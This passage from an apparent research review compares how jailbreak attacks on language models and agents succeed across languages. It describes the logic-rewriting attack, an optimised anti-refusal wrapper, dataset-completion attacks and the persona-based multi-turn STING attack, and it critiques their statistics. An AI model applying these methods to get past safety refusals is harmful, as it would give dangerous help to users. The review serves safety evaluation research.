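or about 32% to 68%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, is about 33% to 67%. If the same attack succeeds in 10 of 30 trials in another language, the gap of 17 percentage points has a simple 95% interval from about −8 to 41 points, so the attack might actually work better in the second language.

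Comparing lift between two languages is harder still, because it takes four success rates, one with the attack and one without it in each language. With 30 independent trials for each rate and true rates near 50%, the difference in lift has a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. Halving that margin by adding trials would take four times as many. Using the same requests for all four rates can also reduce it, because some requests are harder than others in every language.

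A result of zero is uncertain too. If a model gives no harmful replies to 47 requests, the number Marx and Dunaiski kept after filtering, the Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to about 8%. Sending each request ten times would show how much the replies vary, but would be less informative than testing 470 different requests. Near-duplicate requests also add less information than distinct ones, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb.

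## Fixed jailbreaks moved into other languages

A fixed attack that works in English can fail in another language, or it can seem to work there only because the model refuses plain requests less often. The lift shows how much the wrapper itself contributes in language *l*:

$$D(l)=p(\text{attack},l)-p(\text{plain},l)$$

Here *p* is the success rate. Suppose the detective publisher's chatbot gives away the ending in response to 5% of ordinary questions in English, and 80% when the user claims to have read the book. In Swahili the figures are 60% and 85%. The final rate is higher in Swahili, but the claim added 75 percentage points in English and only 25 in Swahili. Most of the Swahili failures would have happened without the claim, so training the chatbot to ignore it would help much less than in English.

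If the effects of language and wrapper are additive, *D*(*l*) is the same in every language. It was nearly the same for the English role-play wrapper that Deng and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5, but it has varied much more across languages in later results.

### Two attacks in ten languages

Atil and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, covering six models, ten languages and requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. They used two fixed attacks published by other researchers. The logic attack rewrites the request as a logical expression and presents it as an exercise in formal semantics. The optimised wrapper adds rules against typical refusals and a string of tokens. The wrapper's wording came from a search for text that made GPT-4o more likely to begin by agreeing, but it did not change during the experiment.

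GPT-4o also judged the replies, labelling each one safe, unsafe or invalid. Native speakers checked 100 labels in every language except Swahili, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English.

Subtracting the plain rates from the attack rates gives these lifts for the optimised wrapper on HarmBench, in percentage points:

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
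|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | −6.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 10.5 | 80.5 | 93.5 | 85.5 | 19.5 |
| German | 27.5 | 28.0 | 79.5 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| Chinese | 27.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 88.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Arabic | 11.5 | 6.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
| Turkish | −1.0 | 39.0 | 64.5 | 82.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Korean | 13.5 | 14.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
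| Bengali | 74.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 72.5 | 18.5 | 49.5 |
| Swahili | 32.0 | 41.5 | 55.5 | 43.5 | 36.0 | 52.5 |
| Telugu | 34.5 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 35.5 | 10.0 | 32.0 |

GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 8% of plain Bengali requests and 82% of wrapped ones. In Turkish the wrapper made no detectable difference, with 12 unsafe replies out of 200 without it and 10 with it. The pattern was almost reversed for the smaller Qwen model, where the wrapper raised the unsafe rate from 11.5% to 99% in English but only from 47.5% to 58% in Telugu. The 58% alone would overstate the wrapper's effect in Telugu, because the model already answered nearly half the requests without it.

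The effects of the wrapper and the language do not simply add together. Adding GPT-4o's English lift to its plain rate in Bengali predicts an unsafe rate of 19%, but the actual rate was 82%. The same sum for the smaller Qwen model in Telugu gives an impossible 135%. Lift cannot exceed the share of requests that the model refused or failed to answer without the wrapper, so it will tend to be smaller where plain refusal is weak. Dividing the lift by that share roughly corrects for this. The smaller Qwen model's lift was 99% of the maximum possible in English and 20% in Telugu, so this limit explains only part of the gap. Llama 70B's lifts in English and Telugu were nearly equal (34 and 32 points), but they were 39% and 63% of the maximum possible.

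The results on AdvBench were similar. GPT-4o's unsafe rate in Bengali went from under 1% to 92.5%, while in Turkish it reached only 2.9%.

Oddly, a wrapper tuned on GPT-4o succeeded on only 15% of English requests to that model, but on at least 94.5% of those to three of the open models. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o since the tuning, though Atil and colleagues don't discuss this.

On GPT-4o, the logic attack's lift on HarmBench was between 40 and 60 points in all ten languages, whereas the optimised wrapper's lift ranged from −1 to 74. The model, requests and languages were the same for both attacks, so a language that protects GPT-4o from one wrapper may not protect it from another.

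The logic attack often backfired on the open models. In eight of the 12 combinations of an open model and a low-resource language, the model gave fewer unsafe replies to the logical expression than to the plain request. The smaller Qwen model's rate of unsafe replies in Telugu fell from 47.5% to 19%. Presumably it could read a Telugu sentence well enough to answer it but couldn't follow the logical version.

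The logic attack is also sensitive to wording. When Atil and colleagues replaced the names in the expressions with synonyms, GPT-4o's unsafe rate on HarmBench changed by 6 to 30 points, depending on the language. Translators also choose between synonyms, so their choices could explain some of the differences between languages.

### Whether high-resource languages are more vulnerable

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They base this mainly on ranking the languages by safety for each model and combining the ranks. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks.

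Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so a gap of one point counts as much as a gap of 60. The average unsafe rates on HarmBench, across all six models, give a more mixed picture:

| Type of prompt | Four high-resource languages | Three medium-resource languages | Three low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.0% | 16.0% | 27.6% |
| Logic attack | 52.0% | 51.4% | 36.8% |
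| Optimised wrapper | 62.0% | 66.3% | 64.5% |

The conclusion holds for the logic attack. Under the optimised wrapper, however, the three groups have almost the same average, and Bengali has the highest rate, at 71%. Both attacks raise the rate more in high-resource languages, but for the optimised wrapper this is because the plain rates are lower in those languages.

Even these averages combine models that behave in opposite ways. The next table gives each model's unsafe rates under the optimised wrapper and its score on a Swahili multiple-choice exam, which Atil and colleagues used to measure general ability.

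| Target model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Swahili exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 52.7% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5% | 25.5% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.9% | 84.8% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9% | 71.2% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.3% | 80.7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.9% | 72.0% | 35% |

The three models with poor Swahili were more vulnerable in high-resource languages, while the three with better Swahili were more vulnerable in low-resource ones, though Sonnet only slightly. The pattern was the same on AdvBench. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand the attackers' tricks better in high-resource languages, which is consistent with the weaker models' results. A model with good Swahili can understand the tricks in Swahili too, so any weakness in its Swahili safety training makes it more vulnerable.

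Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect. The three weaker models failed on 94.5% to 99.5% of wrapped requests in English, so their failure rates could hardly be higher in other languages. Six models are too few to separate this effect from that of comprehension.

Resource level is also a poor predictor of the results for individual languages. Under the optimised wrapper, Sonnet's unsafe rate was 0% in English, 45% in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili, but only 8% in Arabic and 13% in Bengali. The three highest rates each came from a different resource level. Nobody checked the Swahili labels, but speakers checked the Chinese and Turkish ones, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

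In English, Sonnet appeared to recognise the wrapper as a trick. The wrapper made it safer than it was on plain requests, 6% of which had received unsafe replies. When asked in English how to disable the tracker on a rental scooter, it pointed out that the user was trying to get instructions from it and declined, but in Turkish it gave a list of steps. This may be because developers trained their models on well-known wrappers in English but not in Turkish. That is a guess, since Anthropic has not published the training data.

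The low unsafe rates in Telugu don't necessarily mean that models refused more often. Atil and colleagues don't count invalid replies as unsafe, but they apparently still include them in the total. All their HarmBench rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if every rate were out of 200. If so, a model that misunderstood every Telugu prompt would have an unsafe rate of zero.

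The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes these results differently, saying that both attacks generalise poorly, with low-resource languages "remaining more vulnerable". The claim about low-resource languages is true on average for the plain requests, and also for the optimised wrapper on GPT-4o and Llama 70B. It is wrong for the logic attack, and it is the opposite of what Atil and colleagues say about the attacks.

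### Which parts of the prompt changed language

Interpreting an increase in attack success in Bengali requires knowing how much of the prompt was in Bengali. For the logic attack, Atil and colleagues translated only the names inside the logical expressions, which put the harmful content in the target language. Much of the disguise is logical notation, which isn't specific to any language.

They don't say whether they translated the rules in the optimised wrapper or left them in English around a translated request. GPT-4o's 74-point increase in Bengali is striking either way, but it doesn't show whether the wrapper itself would work if written in Bengali.

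Which part of a request is translated can affect refusals even without a jailbreak wrapper. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each harmful request into the opening instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content. They translated one part at a time into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. On 190 requests, Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful content was. Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of about 5 points in both languages, while DeepSeek had a similar gap in Spanish and none in Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused more than 97% of the time whichever part was translated.

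Only the Mistral result remained significant after Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons across the four models. The harmful content was also longer than the instruction (an average of 14 characters versus 6 in the Chinese translations), so translating it put more foreign text in the prompt. The effect could come from the amount of foreign text or from its position. Still, the same model can respond noticeably differently to two prompts that are both "half Spanish".

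A full test would vary the language of the wrapper and the language of the request separately. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) did this across 12 South Asian languages and reports that English wrappers transferred strongly to tasks in all of them, with average success rates above 58%. But the wrapped tasks were harmless and based on Wikipedia text. In the version where models could answer freely, the success rate was close to 100%, but any reply without a refusal counted as a jailbreak, even if the model ignored the wrapper and did the harmless task. The rates show that the wrappers seldom caused a refusal, but not whether they could obtain harmful help.

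### An English attack with replies in other languages

*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) examines whether a jailbreak and a foreign language are more effective together. The attack, Involuntary In-Context Learning, presents the harmful request as a missing entry in a small dataset that the model has to complete. It works much like many-shot jailbreaking, but with only a few examples.

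Addagada tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, with 30 requests from HarmBench and 30 from FinProof, a set on financial crime. The request and the data stayed in English. To test other languages, Addagada added an instruction to write the missing entry in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A Gemini model judged whether each reply was on topic, specific and usable.

| Target and requests | Plain English | Attack, English reply | Spanish reply | Hindi reply | Arabic reply |
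|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, HarmBench | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Flash, HarmBench | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Flash-Lite, FinProof | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Flash, FinProof | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

The attack was very effective in English and usually weaker when the reply had to be in another language. The largest drop was for Flash on the financial requests, where the success rate fell from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic. Each rate is based on 30 requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the Arabic rate is 19% to 51%, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

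Addagada did not test plain requests with replies in the other languages, so the size of each lift is unknown. But the table sets an upper limit, because a plain rate can't be below zero. For Flash with Arabic replies on the financial requests, the attack added at most 33 points, compared with 100 in English. By the same reasoning, the lift was smaller than in English in at least 10 of the 12 comparisons. In these tests, the attack and the change of reply language did not reinforce each other.

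The statistical evidence for a general pattern is weaker than Addagada's summary suggests. Eleven of the 12 non-English results are below the corresponding English result. If each were equally likely to fall above or below, independently of the others, the probability of 11 or more falling below would be about 0.003, or 0.006 if equally lopsided results in the other direction are included. But the 12 comparisons aren't independent. Each English result is the baseline for three of them, so an unusually high English result would make all three other languages look worse. The two models are also closely related and answered the same requests. If each of the table's four rows counts as one comparison, the non-English average is below the English result in all four, and the same assumptions give a probability of 1 in 16.

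Addagada repeated the experiment with 20 requests per cell and added a DeepSeek model as a second judge. The two judges agreed on 93% of the replies, and the pattern was the same. This makes an unlucky baseline or a biased judge less likely, though no person graded the replies and the targets were the same two models.

Addagada's main explanation is that the models write less complete and less relevant answers in languages with fewer resources, and the judge marks them down. This is plausible for Hindi, where 90% of the replies that Addagada checked were in the right language. But it can't explain most of the largest drop, because Flash replied in English to 78% to 89% of the financial requests that called for Spanish or Arabic. Addagada suggests that the extra instruction acted as another reason to refuse in those cases. A similarly worded instruction to reply in English would have been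 a useful control, since any added sentence might disrupt this kind of attack.

The harmful text in this experiment was in English, where the models had the best chance of recognising it, and only the answer had to be in Arabic, which they might write less well. The attack therefore lacked the main advantage of using another language, which is weaker refusal of the input. The experiment shows that asking for the answer in Arabic is a poor way to strengthen this attack on these models. It did not test an Arabic request inside the same data, which might do better or worse.

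### English and Mexican Spanish

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) changed the language of both the prompt and the reply. They used 363 jailbreak scenarios that experienced testers had written in English, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Four models that accept images replied in the language of the prompt, and nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the replies were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Any rating above 1 counted as a successful jailbreak.

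| Target model | Text, English | Text, Spanish | With image, English | With image, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% | 31.9% | 34.8% |

The attacks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English on GPT-5 and Mistral's Pixtral Large, and about as often on Claude. They succeeded more often in Spanish on Alibaba's Qwen Omni, which replaced Pixtral as the most vulnerable of the four models. By this measure, a developer who used English tests to choose between Qwen and Pixtral would pick the worse one for Mexican users.

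Ford and colleagues argue that the change of order can't come from one group of raters being more lenient, because leniency would shift every model in the same direction. That rules out a uniform shift, but different raters could still affect some models more than others. If many of Pixtral's replies were borderline between a rating of 1 and 2, a slightly more lenient group would lower Pixtral's rate a lot and hardly affect a model whose replies were clearly harmful or clearly safe. English-speaking raters found Pixtral hard to judge, agreeing on only 52% of ratings. The increase for Qwen is also uncertain. In the analysis of how harmful the replies were, the interval for the difference between its English and Spanish results included zero, so the change of order comes mainly from Pixtral's fall.

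Ford and colleagues' central claim is that attacks based on wording, such as role-play, became weaker in Spanish while attacks using harmful images became stronger. They report an odds ratio of 0.45 for role-play and present it as the change in its effectiveness between English and Spanish. Their detailed results show that it measures the change relative to another technique, adding noise or distractions to the prompt. The odds of success with role-play were 3.2 times the odds with added noise in English and 1.5 times in Spanish, and dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.45. Role-play therefore lost much of its advantage over added noise, but this would also happen if role-play stayed the same and added noise became more effective. The figures for the other four techniques were calculated the same way.

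The odds ratio of 1.58 for harmful images is probably relative too, since the statistical model used text embedded in an image as its reference. Embedded-text attacks may themselves depend on language. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful English text inside an image got unsafe replies from the model PALO up to 35% of the time, while the same content in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu almost never did. Spanish uses the Latin alphabet, so any such effect should be much smaller. But if embedded text became even slightly less effective in Spanish, harmful images would seem more effective by comparison. The overall success rate for prompts with images fell in Spanish, from 26.7% to 22.6%.

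Ford and colleagues attribute their results to safety training that relies mainly on English feedback, which they say makes models sensitive to how jailbreaks work in English. This does not obviously predict weaker attacks in Spanish, because if a model learns to recognise a manipulative role-play only in English, the same role-play should work better in Spanish. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the translations were less persuasive. They reject it because a poor cultural fit should have weakened the image attacks too, but that argument depends on the gain for image attacks being real.

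This study didn't test the plain requests in either language, so it can't show the jailbreaks' lift over them. Qwen Omni's whole increase could come from answering plain harmful requests slightly more often in Spanish than in English.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in how often the attacks succeeded in English explain some of the disagreement. An attack that already succeeds nearly every time has little room to improve in another language, and this was the case for the Gemini models Addagada tested and for three of the open models Atil and colleagues tested. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o resisted the optimised wrapper in English, so it had plenty of room to do better in other languages. Pixtral also fits the pattern, since it had the highest attack success rate in English and the largest drop in Spanish. GPT-5 is an exception, because its rate was low in English and still fell.

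The studies also translated different parts of the exchange. Addagada translated the reply, Ford and colleagues translated everything, and Atil and colleagues translated the request and perhaps the wrapper. Translating a whole attack creates more chances to weaken it. The wrapper that Deng and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 became less effective when translated, and the scripted conversations that Marx and Dunaiski translated in full succeeded less often in all four of their other languages. An English wrapper around a translated request avoids this problem, because the model gets its instructions in the language it follows best and the harmful content in one where refusal may be weaker. If Atil and colleagues left the rules in English, this would be the natural explanation for GPT-4o's Bengali result. But GPT-4o's Turkish result, from the same procedure, shows that the combination doesn't always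 work.

The choice of translator can also affect the success rate. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B with two sets of Russian translations of the same attacks. The success rate was 12.0% with Google's translations and 42.8% with the other set. The two sets had identical success rates on GPT-3.5.

Scoring can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scorers to the same set of replies to low-resource-language requests and got success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. Many of one model's replies that the second scorer accepted only translated the request back into English. Addagada's judge required a specific and usable answer, while Ford and colleagues' Spanish study counted a rating of "mildly harmful" as a success. A language in which the model complies but writes poor answers would therefore look safer in Addagada's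 results than in Ford and colleagues'.

An experiment on a single model could separate most of these effects. Each request would be written in English or the other language and sent with no wrapper, an English wrapper or a translated wrapper, giving six conditions. Asking for replies in each of the two languages would double that to 12 conditions, or 2,400 replies for the 200 requests in HarmBench's standard subset. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested five of the six basic conditions on GPT-3.5, leaving out the English request with a translated wrapper.

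## Adaptive and trained attackers in other languages

Unlike a fixed wrapper, an adaptive attacker can drop a claim that sounds odd in Swahili and try another. It may also find gaps in the target's Swahili refusals that don't exist in English and that a translator would have no reason to look for.

But weak fluency and an unreliable judge can cancel this advantage. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* and the judge recognises a share *s* of the successes, the earlier formula for *k* repeated attempts becomes

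$$1-(1-ps)^k$$

With ten attempts, *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.95, this is 88%. If clumsy Swahili halves *p* and the judge recognises only 60% of successes, it falls to 46%. The judge can also accept a failed attempt, in which case the attacker stops searching without a working jailbreak.

In reinforcement learning, the same errors can lead to reward hacking. An attacker rewarded for incoherent Swahili replies will get better at eliciting them.

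### A multi-turn attack on agents in seven languages

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested an adaptive attack called STING on agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and email. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Its public test set has 44 behaviours, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts.

STING prompts language models without training them. A strategist model creates a persona with an innocent reason for asking, then divides the task into steps. With the detective chatbot, the persona might be a book-club organiser who asks for the list of suspects, then their alibis, then which alibi is false. An attacker model works through the steps in conversation. After each reply, one judge checks for a refusal and another checks whether the agent has completed the current step. The attacker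 rephrases or moves on based on their feedback. An attack succeeds when the agent completes every step. The attacker can try up to ten plans per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the plans in English for every language. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next then wrote the messages in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu, and served as both judges. Exact names, file paths and web addresses could stay in English. Talokar and colleagues adapted the agents' simulated tools and the grading rules to the other languages.

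They report the attack success rate and an AgentHarm score, which measures how much of the task the agent carried out, for example whether it used the right tools in the right order. In English, STING raised the score from 35.1% with a single prompt to 72.7% for Qwen3-Next, from 24.3% to 34.1% for GPT-5.1, and from 45.9% to 50.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the gain may come from repetition, because STING's score is the best from up to ten plans. But repetition alone does not guarantee a gain, since X-Teaming, an earlier adaptive attack designed for chatbots, scored lower than single prompts even with five plans.

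The success rates in the seven languages were:

| Attack language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 85.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| French | 89.2% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 50.6% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 52.8% | 65.3% |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Telugu | 80.1% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Success in any of the seven | 98.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

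Talokar and colleagues conclude that language has a limited effect, and that lower-resource languages don't consistently make agents easier to jailbreak. The second conclusion fits the table well, since Telugu had the lowest rate for Qwen3-Next and one of the lowest for Gemini. But English had the lowest rate for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, by as much as 9 points. A developer who tested those two models only in English would have slightly underestimated the risk.

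The last row pools all seven languages, so the attacker gets up to 70 plans per prompt instead of ten. Sixty more plans in English would presumably have raised the English rate too.

The ranking of languages by AgentHarm score is less stable than the paper suggests. According to its main text, Urdu and Telugu, the two languages with the fewest resources, reach the top two only once across the three targets. In the detailed scores for ten plans, one of them is in the top two for every target, though the text may refer to results with five plans. Most of the differences between languages are only a few points, and the scores have margins of error of about 3 to 6 points.

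Judge errors probably don't explain the small differences between languages. Human annotators checked 570 refusal verdicts and 260 verdicts on completed steps. When the judges reported a refusal or a completed step, they were right at least 98% of the time, and they caught at least 93% of the real cases. But these figures pool all seven languages, and 260 verdicts is only about 37 per language, so the judges could be less accurate in Telugu without the pooled figures showing it.

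Talokar and colleagues also considered whether the agents were more willing to help in low-resource languages but less able to. On harmless versions of the tasks, the three agents scored between 70% and 79% in every language, so a general loss of ability is unlikely. There was some evidence of a narrower problem in Hindi and Telugu, where Qwen3-Next sometimes used the right tools but got output that didn't fulfil the request. These attempts earned a high AgentHarm score without counting as jailbreaks.

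### How quickly the attack succeeds

A success rate after ten plans doesn't distinguish between an agent that fails on the first plan and one that fails on the tenth. Talokar and colleagues therefore borrow methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. If *S* is the number of the first plan that succeeds, the discovery curve is

$$\mathrm{Dis}(s)=\Pr(S\le s)$$

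Suppose an attacker tries up to three plans on each of 100 novels. In English, the first plan reveals 40 endings, the second 20 more and the third another 10, so the cumulative success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7. In Swahili, the plans reveal 10, 20 and 40 endings, so the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.7. Both languages end at 70%, but the English attacks succeed sooner. Adding up the three rates gives 1.7 for English and 1.1 for Swahili. Talokar and colleagues call this sum restricted mean jailbreak discovery and use it to compare agents.

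They estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for cases where observation stops early. Since every unsuccessful attack runs through all ten plans, the estimate equals the share of prompts that have succeeded by plan *s*.

To compare languages, they use the hazard, which is the chance that a plan succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. In the example, the hazard of the second plan is 20/60, or 33%, in English and 20/90, or 22%, in Swahili. Their model for request *i* is

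$$h_i(s\mid\text{language})=h_i^0(s)\,e^{\beta}$$

where *h*⁰ is the hazard in English and *e*^β is the hazard ratio for the other language. Each request has its own baseline, so the comparison allows for some requests being harder than others. A ratio of 1.5 means that, at each stage, the next plan is about one and a half times as likely to work as it would be in English. The 95% confidence intervals for the ratios were:

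| Attack language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Attacks on Gemini succeeded faster in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and attacks on Qwen3-Next succeeded more slowly in Hindi and Telugu. Both patterns are tentative because all the ratios for a model share the same English baseline, so an unusual English result would shift them all. The four wordings of a behaviour are also likely to succeed or fail together, which could make the intervals too narrow.

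The Telugu result for Qwen3-Next shows why speed is worth measuring. The middle of the interval is about 0.57, so each plan was a little over half as likely to succeed as in English. The final success rate was only 5 points lower because the attacks could try ten plans. A test that allowed one plan per prompt would probably have found a wider gap.

### Planning in English or in the target language

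Gemini 3 Pro planned every attack in English, so the plans might have suited English better than Telugu. Talokar and colleagues checked this by having the model write new plans in French, Hindi and Telugu.

| AgentHarm score, up to five plans | French | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, English plans | 67.1% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Next, native-language plans | 68.7% | 71.2% | 69.0% |
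| Gemini 3 Flash, English plans | 46.3% | 48.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, native-language plans | 47.1% | 47.9% | 44.5% |

Native-language plans did slightly better in French and slightly worse in Hindi and Telugu. The largest change was 2.2 points, and all the differences are well within the margin of error.

The English scores given for comparison with these results, 67.9% for Qwen3-Next and 47.0% for Gemini, come from attacks with up to five plans. The English scores in the paper's results by language, 72.6% and 50.9%, come from attacks with up to ten. (A separate comparison of the two budgets gives almost the same five-plan scores, 67.8% and 47.6%.) Qwen3-Next's 71.2% with Hindi plans is above the matching five-plan English score, but would seem to be below English if compared with the ten-plan score.

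The quality of the plans mattered much more than their language. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacker and both judges with a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-Next's score in English, Ukrainian and Telugu barely changed. When they also used a weaker strategist, the average score across the three languages fell from 69.7% to 58.8%, and each language dropped by 9 to 12 points. The weaker attacker did no worse in Telugu than the original one, so fluency wasn't the main limit here. Fluency could still limit attacks in a language like Hmong, which models know much less well.

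For the same step of the same plan, however, the attacker's messages took about five times as many tokens in Telugu as in English. The Telugu messages were also less similar in meaning to the English ones than messages in any other language, though this may be partly because the similarity model handles Telugu poorly.

### Five-turn conversations

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, found a much larger effect of language. Their method, MM-ART, begins with an adversarial opening message in one of seven categories, such as misinformation or self-injury. An attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, for five turns in all. The attacker works only in English because the researchers found its messages got worse in other languages. A translation service turns each message into the target language and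 each reply back into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the replies in English.

They tested six open-weight models released in 2024. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply in five turns.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.0% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Spanish | 29.3% | 38.0% | 37.7% | 44.7% |
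| French | 31.4% | 37.4% | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| German | 34.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| Arabic | 45.1% | 47.3% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 51.5% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| Japanese | 65.4% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 71.1% |

Singhania and colleagues give an average of 68.5% for the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but that excludes Arabic, which lowers the average to 65.3%. The order of the languages doesn't follow resource level, since Japanese has far more text on the web than Hindi. Meta did not officially support Japanese in the four Llama models, which may help explain the high Japanese rates. But Meta didn't officially support Arabic either, and those models were safer in Arabic than in Hindi, which it did support.

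The paper reports that models show up to 195% more vulnerabilities in other languages than in the standard single-turn English test. This figure appears to combine the effects of language and conversation length. The English rate rose by 71% between the first and fifth turns, which implies a first-turn rate of about 24%. The Japanese rate after five turns is roughly 195% higher than that first-turn rate, but only 74% higher than the English rate after five turns.

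The effect of conversation length is also hard to interpret. The measure counts any unsafe reply up to a given turn, so it cannot fall as the conversation goes on. Sending five separate opening messages on the same topic would give the attacker more chances than sending one, and comparing the conversations with this baseline would show how much the attacker gained by adapting. The judge's false alarms accumulate over the turns too, which would inflate the Hindi rate more than the English one if replies translated from Hindi were harder to judge.

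### Why the two tests differ

French and Hindi are the only non-English languages in both tests. The results for French are similar: the attack success rate was 7.5 points above English on average in MM-ART, and 4 to 6 points above on the three agents that STING attacked. For Hindi, the rate was 25 points above English in MM-ART, but in STING it ranged from 2 points below English to 9 above.

One likely reason is that the studies tested different models. MM-ART's gaps were widest on the small Llama models, while Talokar and colleagues tested newer models that handled harmless tasks about equally well in every language. The studies also define success differently. In MM-ART, one unsafe reply on the general topic counts as a success, but in STING the agent has to complete every step of a particular task. A model could easily say something offensive in a Hindi conversation without being able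 to finish a long task.

The style of attack may matter too. MM-ART opens with an adversarial message, so a model whose refusals are weaker in Hindi may fail immediately. STING makes each step look innocent, so a model trained to refuse has less to detect, even in English. STING also allows up to ten plans per prompt, so an attack that starts badly in one language can still succeed. Running both methods against the same models with the same number of messages would help separate these explanations.

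### What is untested for trained attackers

The attackers in STING and MM-ART were ordinary language models following instructions. Neither test shows whether skills an attacker learns through RL in English carry over to another language.

Work on RL-trained attackers has mostly not addressed whether they succeed in other languages. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained a small policy to choose edits to a jailbreak template, but left tests on multilingual data to future work. One of their targets, Tiny-aya-global, was a multilingual model, but the requests came from AdvBench, which is in English. They also added an optional language edit together with four other edits. The attacker did worse with the larger set, and the language edit might have helped, done nothing or caused the whole decline.

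Padmakumar and colleagues did not set out to train or test their attacker outside English, but it wrote some attacks in other languages because its instructions sometimes suggested a less common language as a disguise. This gave it some practice outside English, but they don't report success rates by language, and it isn't clear whether the practice helped.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's training on direct prompt injection covered a broader mix of languages than earlier datasets did. However, they do not break down their main results by language, and those results concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They also mention *DuoGuard* (2025), which uses RL with two competing models to build multilingual guard models. They say its attacker faces only a classifier, not a chat model that has to answer as well as refuse.

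*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists three recent examples of multilingual red teaming: a method that mixes languages within a prompt, a Polish version of an automated prompt generator, and MM-ART. It doesn't describe any of them as using a trained attacker. None of these works compares an attacker's jailbreaks in another language before and after RL training in English, though the survey is about toxicity and could easily have missed a relevant test.

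### An experiment on transfer

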